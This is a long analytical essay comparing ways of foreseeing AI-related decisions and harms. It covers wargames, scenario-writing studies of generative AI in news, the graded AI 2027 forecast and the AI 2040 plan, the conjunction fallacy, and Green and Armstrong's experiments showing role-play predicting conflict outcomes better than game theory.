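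The lack of comparison groups is harder to excuse. Players said that being able to identify the attacker quickly would change their response, but no group in Robot Insurgency could do this in the first turn. Smith and colleagues plan to give players that ability in future sessions and to have them criticise ready-made playbooks. If they run the new version later with different people, they won't know whether a change in the results comes from the new ability or the new players. To find out, they would have to assign groups to the two versions at random.

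They would also need many groups. People in the same room influence each other, so for this purpose the ten Viral Uplift sessions are closer to ten observations than to 119. Suppose ten groups play Robot Insurgency, and four of the five that can identify the attacker choose to work with China, compared with one of the five that can't. If the new capability made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. A result of five against none would be much more convincing, since chance would produce it less than 1% of the time.

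Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of a scenario will let them judge which policies are best. More runs would show which policies players prefer, but not which ones work, because the players' choices don't affect the crisis. To learn which policies work, RAND would need a model of how the crisis responds to each policy, or at least outside experts who rate the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

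## Written scenarios as a way to find harms

RAND writes crisis stories for officials to discuss, while scenario-writing studies use stories as data. Participants write or read a short story about a possible future, with a setting, characters with goals, and a plot in which the characters' actions lead to harm. Researchers then code each story by labelling its harms, their causes and the people responsible.

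Suppose a participant writes about an editor who needs to cut costs and publishes AI-written articles without checking them. One of the articles falsely accuses a teacher of theft. A researcher coding this story might record two harms (false news and a damaged reputation), one cause (economic pressure) and one responsible party (the editor).

Researchers in Amsterdam and at Northwestern University have used this method since 2023 to study generative AI in the news. Their first study collected harms, and the later ones tested remedies. The first two studies are now mostly of historical interest because they date from 2023 and 2024, and the second used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

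### Collecting harms from 119 stories

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 156 people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words set five years in the future. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists, and a third worked in information technology. The main character had to have the same role as the writer. The researchers dropped 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that they suspected were written with AI, which left 119.

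Two researchers separately coded the same 30 stories and agreed on a set of labels, and one of them then coded the rest. They listed 50 harms under ten themes, such as labour, politics and media quality. They also recorded how people and AI combined to cause the harm. Some characters spread false news on purpose, some were careless, and others knew the AI was unreliable but used it because they feared losing their jobs.

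All three groups wrote about job losses and false news. Harm to people's well-being came up mainly in the news consumers' stories, and security problems mainly in the technology workers'. This suggests that it's worth recruiting several groups, but some of the difference probably arose because the researchers told each group whom to write about.

Participants then considered a draft EU rule that would require labels on AI-generated content. Of those who answered, 43 thought it would be highly effective against the harm in their own story, and 23 thought it would have no effect. Those who doubted the rule expected that readers would ignore the labels and that people who spread lies wouldn't comply.

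### The same story under a labelling duty

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos tried to measure what such a rule would change. GPT-4 wrote three stories for each of the 50 harms, set in the United States in 2029. Two researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm, which left 117 stories about 39 harms. GPT-4 also rewrote each story as if the final version of the rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, were in force. Then 234 Americans rated both versions from 1 to 5 on four measures. Average severity was 3.66 for the original stories and 3.27 for the rewritten ones. The drop was statistically significant for seven of the ten themes, but not for education, security or social cohesion.

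One of the stories is about Emily, a young journalist in New York whose employer uses an AI called ODYSSEY to write and check the news. ODYSSEY writes an article reporting record low unemployment, but Emily's brother can't find a job. She and a friend discover that ODYSSEY was trained on data that is years out of date. In the rewritten version, the article is labeled "AI-generated". Emily has always trusted articles with this label because she believes that a human editor has reviewed them. She then makes the same discovery.

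The story illustrates errors in the news. These are the average ratings for all three stories about that harm:

| Measure | Original | With labelling duty |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Plausibility | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| Number of people affected | 3.44 | 3.33 |
| Risk specific to vulnerable people | 3.11 | 3.22 |

None of these changes is significant. Six people rated each story, which should give 18 ratings per harm, but the published averages seem to come from about nine. If so, two people each raising their score by one point would explain the whole increase in severity.

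GPT-4 also got the rule backwards. Under Article 50, a publisher doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A label is therefore a sign of less human checking, but Emily takes it as a sign of more. Labels could do harm if real readers made the same mistake. That is worth testing, but the ratings can't show how many readers would do so.

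The result was very different for a story about Mary, a reader trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, she notices the labels, starts to question what she reads and looks for human-written articles with opposing views. Average severity fell by 2 points, from 4.67. But the drop depends on GPT-4 having written that Mary notices the labels and acts on them, which the doubters in the 2023 study did not expect readers to do.

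The change in ratings measures how much less serious a harm seems to people who read a story about life under the rule. It does not measure whether publishers would comply, whether readers would notice the labels, or whether the labels would change what readers believe. To study the effect on readers, researchers could randomly assign people to read labelled or unlabelled articles, then compare what the two groups believe.

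The 2024 study also had no control in which GPT-4 rewrote each story without adding a new law, so some of the fall in severity may have come from the rewriting rather than the law.

### Who should do what

In the next study, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), 40 Americans read GPT-4's stories about ten of the harms. For each story, they suggested their own actions and said who should take them, such as news publishers checking facts or schools teaching pupils to question what they read. The researchers removed duplicates and ideas that no policy could bring about, which left 228 pairs of a party and an action. A second group of 86 people rated how much they agreed with each pair and how urgent it was.

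People named governments most often, in 27% of all pairs, but governments appeared in only 10% of the pairs ranked among the top five priorities for a harm. News publishers' share rose from 21% to 36%. Bans and limits on AI ranked low. One of the highest-ranked remedies for loss of control was to require users' consent before training certain AI systems, though it had come up only once in the first survey. Counting suggestions would therefore have been a poor way to find the remedies people valued.

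Some of the ideas were unworkable or dangerous, such as having governments punish people for sharing false information. Choosing between remedies therefore also requires expert judgement.

### Searching through two billion combinations

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combined all these elements in May 2026. They looked for good sets of remedies for three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations, far too many for people to rate. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection:

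1. A program picks sets of remedies at random.
2. For each set, a language model rewrites three stories about the harm as if those remedies were in force.
3. OpenAI's model o3-mini rates the old and new versions.
4. The program scores each set, combines high-scoring sets into new ones, makes a few random changes and repeats the process until the best score stops improving.

The score is α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support, where the user chooses the three weights. Harm reduction is the fall in the ratings for severity and number of people affected. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, and the public support figures came from the 2025 study.

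| Weights | Average number of remedies chosen | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Half on harm reduction, a quarter each on cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| All on harm reduction | 11 | 1.76 |

When the search ignored cost, two thirds of the chosen sets included at least one remedy that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible.

With equal weights, a single remedy usually achieved almost three quarters of the reduction that eleven did. For political manipulation, that remedy was for technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data. This is unlikely to do so much against real political manipulation. It more likely worked so well here because a story of about 340 words has one main problem, which a language model can easily solve with any sensible remedy.

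The researchers compared o3-mini's severity ratings of 18 stories with the average ratings of 109 people and found a correlation of 0.79. But people disagreed widely with each other. In the 2024 data, agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model can therefore predict an average opinion that few individuals hold.

Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. They suggest using the results to decide which policies deserve a proper evaluation. At $60 to $180 per run, the method is cheap enough for this, but it would save money only if remedies that work well in stories also tend to work well in practice. Researchers could test that by including some remedies whose real effects are known.

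### AI 2027 as a forecast

Those stories are about a page long and each shows one harm. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much longer and follows a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and had written a similar forecast in 2021 that stopped at 2026. *AI 2027* draws on trends, expert feedback and wargames, including the team's own tabletop exercise. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, working out what would follow from the one before. It has two endings. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the one where the race continues leads to human extinction, and the one where it slows down leads to an irreversible concentration of power.

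The stated goal was predictive accuracy, so it's fair to compare the story with events. The team did this for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
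| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The team estimates that the measured quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. This figure depends on how they average the 15 numerical forecasts. Seven of them concern computing power, and counting all 15 equally gives 75%.

The team judged most of the other forecasts to be on pace, including one that coding agents would start to transform programming while AI personal assistants struggled to attract users. This is weaker evidence because the team graded its own forecasts and some were easy. They admit, for example, that their description of how companies write rules for their models was already true when they published it.

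Critics have also questioned the mathematics behind the dates. One of the forecasting models tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the blogger titotal objected in 2025 that this length reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of the data. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes five months, infinitely many take only 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The team accepted some of the criticism and has since built a new model, but the question of when task lengths become infinite came up again in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the authors.

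The team also found an error in a graph it had shared. Progress in coding was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the original model. Whether progress looks slow or on schedule therefore depends on which curve is treated as the forecast.

The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research also did badly. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because a trial that found AI tools slowed programmers down had not yet come out. It says the grade is therefore arguably too harsh. That is a fair defence of the predicted trend, but the forecast was still wrong about the starting point.

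The team now compares real progress with the story, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as the team expects. The team's own forecasts became later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the team's dates slightly earlier again.

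### AI 2040 as a plan

The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 after about a year of work. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal to prevent runaway AI progress, with checks on compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Life still changes enormously, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

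A plan should be judged by whether its steps would work and whether leaders could be persuaded to take them. Comparing it with events would be a poor test, since a plan can be good even if nobody follows it. One reader of the announcement objected that the story has political leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it leaves out the obvious possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies.

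The team says the plan is plausible enough to aim for, which doesn't answer the point about a takeover. It has since published suggestions for further work and, in August, proposals for US regulation.

In the blog review *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), Bayesian Investor describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects the real future to be harder for people to understand. This criticism applies to most stories about advanced AI. Readers need to be able to follow a story, so its author has a reason to leave out developments that would make no sense to them.

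### Why added detail can mislead

The main objection to using stories for forecasting is that details make a story more convincing but less probable. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either event. Judging otherwise is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked 142 of the students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer fits the description better, and 85% chose it, but it can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

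Experienced forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* break off relations with the United States. The average estimates were 0.14% and 0.47%, so adding a cause made the break seem more than three times as likely.

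A long scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 35% chance. With twenty steps, it has a 12% chance. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily conclude that the whole story is likely.

The usual reply is that scenarios are meant to widen the list of harms, not to estimate their probability. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in AI progress) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans against each. A plan that fails in one of these futures has a weakness worth knowing about, even if nobody can say how likely that future is. Kieslich and colleagues also asked for plausible stories rather than predictions.

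This reply works well for those studies but only partly for *AI 2027*, which aims to predict. Its authors do describe it as one of many possible futures, and the whole story was always unlikely to come true exactly as written. But its details let people check the revenue forecast and the test score separately, so they could learn more from it than from a vaguer story, even though a vaguer one would have been more likely to come true.

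Probability also matters when researchers choose which harms to work on. The 2025 study picked its ten harms partly by how plausible readers had found GPT-4's stories. Those ratings might partly reflect how well the stories were told. It would be safer to ask people how likely a harm is before they read a story about it, and to ask for a number of cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the share of people who made the error fell from 65% to 25% when they were asked for a number of people out of 100 instead of a percentage.

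The range of harms a scenario study finds depends on who writes the stories and what they are asked to write about. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to well-being without naming specific harms, nine were about mental harm and none were about physical harm, which the human writers had included. None of the 119 stories by the human writers mentioned AI's harm to the environment, probably because the instructions had told them to write about the news.

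## Tests of which method predicts decisions best

A direct way to compare methods is to use each one to forecast the same decisions and count how often the forecasts are right. Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, did this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) with real conflicts, none of which involved AI.

Green opens the paper with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives had role-played their competitors in a new wholesale market, but ignored the result because it clashed with their beliefs about the market. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

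### Six disguised conflicts

The six conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a steelmaker's investment decision and a fight over revenue in American football. Green used obscure or disguised cases so that few people would recognise them. Everyone chose from a fixed list of possible decisions. For the football dispute, the options were a long strike, a medium one, a short one or none. (The players went on a long strike.) There were three groups of forecasters:

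- Game theorists: Green emailed 558 of them, and 21 sent back 99 usable forecasts. They worked alone and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict on average.
- Unaided judges: 290 people, mostly students, read the description and picked the likeliest decision, which gave 207 forecasts.
- Role-players: 933 people, mostly students, produced 158 forecasts in groups. Each person took one role, and the group acted out the conflict until it reached a decision or ran out of time. Its decision counted as the forecast.

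On average across the conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, the unaided judges 28% and the role-players 64%. Picking an option at random would have been right 27% of the time.

One conflict accounts for nearly all of the game theorists' advantage over the unaided judges. It concerned a drug company's board, and the consumers on the other side had no part in the role-play. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, role-players 76% and unaided judges 34%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left this conflict out because the two sides never interact. (This is the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*.) Without it, game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and role-players 61%.

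### Three conflicts that should have suited game theory

Some commentators suggested that game theory might do better on other types of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore looked up the kinds of real conflict researchers had applied game theory to and added three similar ones: a corporate takeover, a dispute over an employee's pay grade and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over river water. The table combines these three with five of the original six, leaving out the drug company.

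| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists want government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players want more of the revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Phone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker considers new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
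| Employee disputes a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts, with an average of 39%, but the role-players averaged 63% on them. (An earlier version of the study, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, gives 32% for the students.)

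Running several role-plays of the same conflict made predictions much more accurate. The groups' most common decision matched the actual decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three.

These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics and conflict managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing students.

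### Experts and analogies

Specialists also did badly, so the game theorists' poor results may not be due to knowing little about strikes or takeovers. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave the same eight conflicts to specialists, such as industrial relations experts for the pay disputes. Using their own judgement, the specialists were right 32% of the time. Those with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

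Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. This format greatly reduces the conjunction fallacy, but here students were right 33% of the time with either format.

Experts did better with a method called structured analogies. Each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is and notes which of the possible decisions best matches its outcome. Someone else then derives the forecast from these answers. For the takeover, an expert might recall two earlier bids, rate them 8 and 5 out of 10 for similarity, and note that the one rated 8 ended in a sale at a higher price. That outcome would then be the forecast.

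*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), a doctoral thesis, found that forecasts made using structured analogies were right 45% of the time. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reported 46%, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Forecasts from those experts are about as accurate as role-play and need far fewer people, but only some experts meet both conditions.

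### The dispute over the experiments

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the 2002 study with several commentaries and a reply. One criticism was that six conflicts are too few. Running 158 role-plays doesn't solve this, because 20 groups acting out the same strike reveal little about other kinds of conflict. Armstrong treated each conflict as a single observation and found that, if the two methods were equally good, a result this favourable to role-play would occur 3% of the time. In the follow-up, role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

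Testing more conflicts still wouldn't help if the researchers had picked an unusual set. Researchers could instead select real conflicts at random, as Roth, Erev and colleagues (2007) did with games in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*. Roth and colleagues argue that a theory can be useful even if experiments show that it isn't exactly true, so they measured how close its predictions came on average across the games.

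The fixed lists of answers made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over, when they already knew what to include. Role-players also did much better than game theorists in the other two, the football and nurses' disputes (60% to 29% and 82% to 50%), so the lists don't seem to explain role-play's advantage. All the methods might do worse without a list, though.

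A wrong forecast can still be useful, such as a forecast of a medium strike when a long one follows. Five people therefore rated, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

Lack of time does not seem to have limited the game theorists' accuracy. In the first study, those who spent more than 40 minutes on a conflict were right 40% of the time, compared with 36% for those who spent up to 25 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked afterwards, nine of 12 said that more time would not have changed their answers. Lack of information is harder to rule out, because everyone worked from the same short description, and Green concedes that game theorists might have done better if they had collected their own information.

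A more serious problem is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Five economics students rated how far each explanation given with the first study's forecasts applied game theory, from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. In the follow-up, Green found no sign that anyone had built a formal model and suggested a study that requires one. The experiments therefore show that a game theorist's quick opinion is not very useful, but they don't test models like Fudenberg and Koh's, which take months to build and make their assumptions explicit.

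Armstrong thought that the design favoured game theory. The game theorists were volunteers who knew that Green would publish their names, and they could skip conflicts they found difficult. Many of the student role-players took part only because they were in class that day, and few had done a role-play before. These are fair points, but the volunteers may not have been the best game theorists. Ten of those who declined said that game theory didn't suit the problems or that they needed more information, and these ten may have understood the limits of game theory better than those who took part.

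Armstrong was not a neutral judge either. Much of the role-play data came from Armstrong's earlier work. With the editor's permission, Armstrong had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers.

Some game theorists say that their field isn't meant for this kind of forecasting. Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) is a blog summary of a commentary by George Wright, who thought that game theory forecasts general market behaviour and laboratory games better than one-off conflicts. But the follow-up quotes a textbook by Dixit and Skeath that recommends game theory for predicting what decision makers will do.

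In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to the commentators, Green (2002) argued that other uses of game theory may be ill founded if it can't forecast. This is true of some uses. For example, a regulator that sets an expected fine just above 2 based on a model relies on a forecast of how developers will react. But a model that can't predict what a particular company will do can still reveal a possibility worth checking, such as that a weak safety rule could make products less safe.

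### Why role-play might work

Green and Armstrong think role-play predicts decisions well because it is more realistic. People in a conflict react to each other many times, and an observer can't easily work through all those reactions alone.

People also get carried away. *behavioral decision making forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Hersh Shefrin's commentary, describes an auction at Harvard Business School in which the top two bidders both had to pay their last bid, but only the winner got the one-dollar prize. Once the bidding reached a dollar, each kept bidding because they preferred a small loss to losing their whole bid, and the organisers stopped the auction at $3.10. Role-players can get carried away in the same way as the people they represent, but a model that assumes perfectly rational players may leave this behaviour out.

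Role-plays can also reveal a risk that most observers miss. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, while the figure from role-plays was 42%. Both methods predicted that an agreement was more likely, but the contract was cancelled.

### How far the results apply to AI

The results apply best to AI decisions that resemble these conflicts, in which two or more parties want different things, the options are fairly clear, and the decision will come soon. For example, a dispute between a developer and a regulator over a release date fits this description well, unlike a forecast of how the race to AGI will end.

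The 62% also may not hold for every kind of role-play. Green's groups usually needed an hour or less to reach one decision, and no facilitator ruled on what happened next. A session of Intelligence Rising simulates a decade or more and depends on a facilitator's rulings, so an early error can affect everything after it. RAND's crisis exercises are more like the drug company case, because all the players are on the same side. Role-players did well in that case, but it is only one case.

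Good analogies are hard to find for some AI scenarios. Few experts have direct experience of anything close to an AI agent that copies itself across the internet, so few would meet the conditions that gave 60% accuracy. Analogies are easier to find for more ordinary decisions, such as a company's choice between delay and risk. Someone who has worked on drug approvals or aircraft recalls may know several such cases.

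Nobody can list every possible outcome of a harm that has no precedent, or score a forecast of a disaster that hasn't happened. A method that predicts release dates well might still be poor at finding new dangers.

Some of the players may also be AI agents. Students can imagine being a union negotiator, but they have no special insight into how an AI agent will act. If the agent's model is available, researchers can have it play the role with the instructions it will have when deployed. This avoids the problem of using models as stand-ins for people, but researchers would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

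### A fair test with AI decisions

All the comparisons above come from Green and Armstrong, and all used past conflicts. In 2005, Green could find no comparable research by others and called for tests on unresolved conflicts, of which AI offers many. The AI Futures Project has scored its own forecasts for 2025, but it tested only one method, and many of the forecasts were about quantities such as revenue rather than decisions.

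Suppose a regulator has asked a developer to postpone a new model until outside tests are finished, and the developer has to decide by 31 March 2027. It could release the model on time, offer it only to selected customers, postpone it or cancel it. A comparison might work like this:

1. An organiser with no stake in any method picks this decision and others at random from a long list of pending ones. The organiser writes the options, adding "something else" to each list, and prepares one file of information.
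2. Separate teams use game theory, role-play, written scenarios, language models and structured analogies. Each has about ten hours of expert time per decision, or the equivalent in cheaper labour. By Green's estimates, that would pay for ten role-plays with six students each.
3. Each team gives a probability for every option before a deadline. The organiser keeps the forecasts secret until the decision, because a developer that reads them might change its plans.
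4. The organiser scores the forecasts and compares them with those of unaided experts and with a simple rule, such as assuming that every company keeps to its announced schedule.

The game theory team would have to submit its payoffs, the order of moves and the equilibrium concept, so that the test measures game theory and not only the judgment of the people using it. If its model had several equilibria, the team would have to say how likely each one was. The role-play team could use the share of its groups that chose each option as the probability of that option. Scenario writers could give their probabilities before and after writing, which would show whether writing the story improved their forecast or only made them more confident.

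The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such forecasts are. For each option, the organiser subtracts the outcome (1 if the option occurred, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose a team gives the four main options 10%, 30%, 60% and 0%, and nothing to "something else". The team scores 0.26 if the developer postpones the model (the 60% option), but 1.26 if the developer releases it on time (the 10% option). A team that gave each of the four options 25% would score 0.75 in either case.

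Supporters of each method should run it themselves, so that nobody can blame a poor result on a half-hearted attempt. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a prominent game theorist, would probably welcome the contest. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that game theory models can predict well and that comparative tournaments are the best way to evaluate methods.

The smaller the difference in accuracy between two methods, the more decisions are needed to detect it. If one method picks the right option 60% of the time and another 30%, about 45 decisions would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, assuming the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. If the rates are 50% and 40%, it would take about 390.
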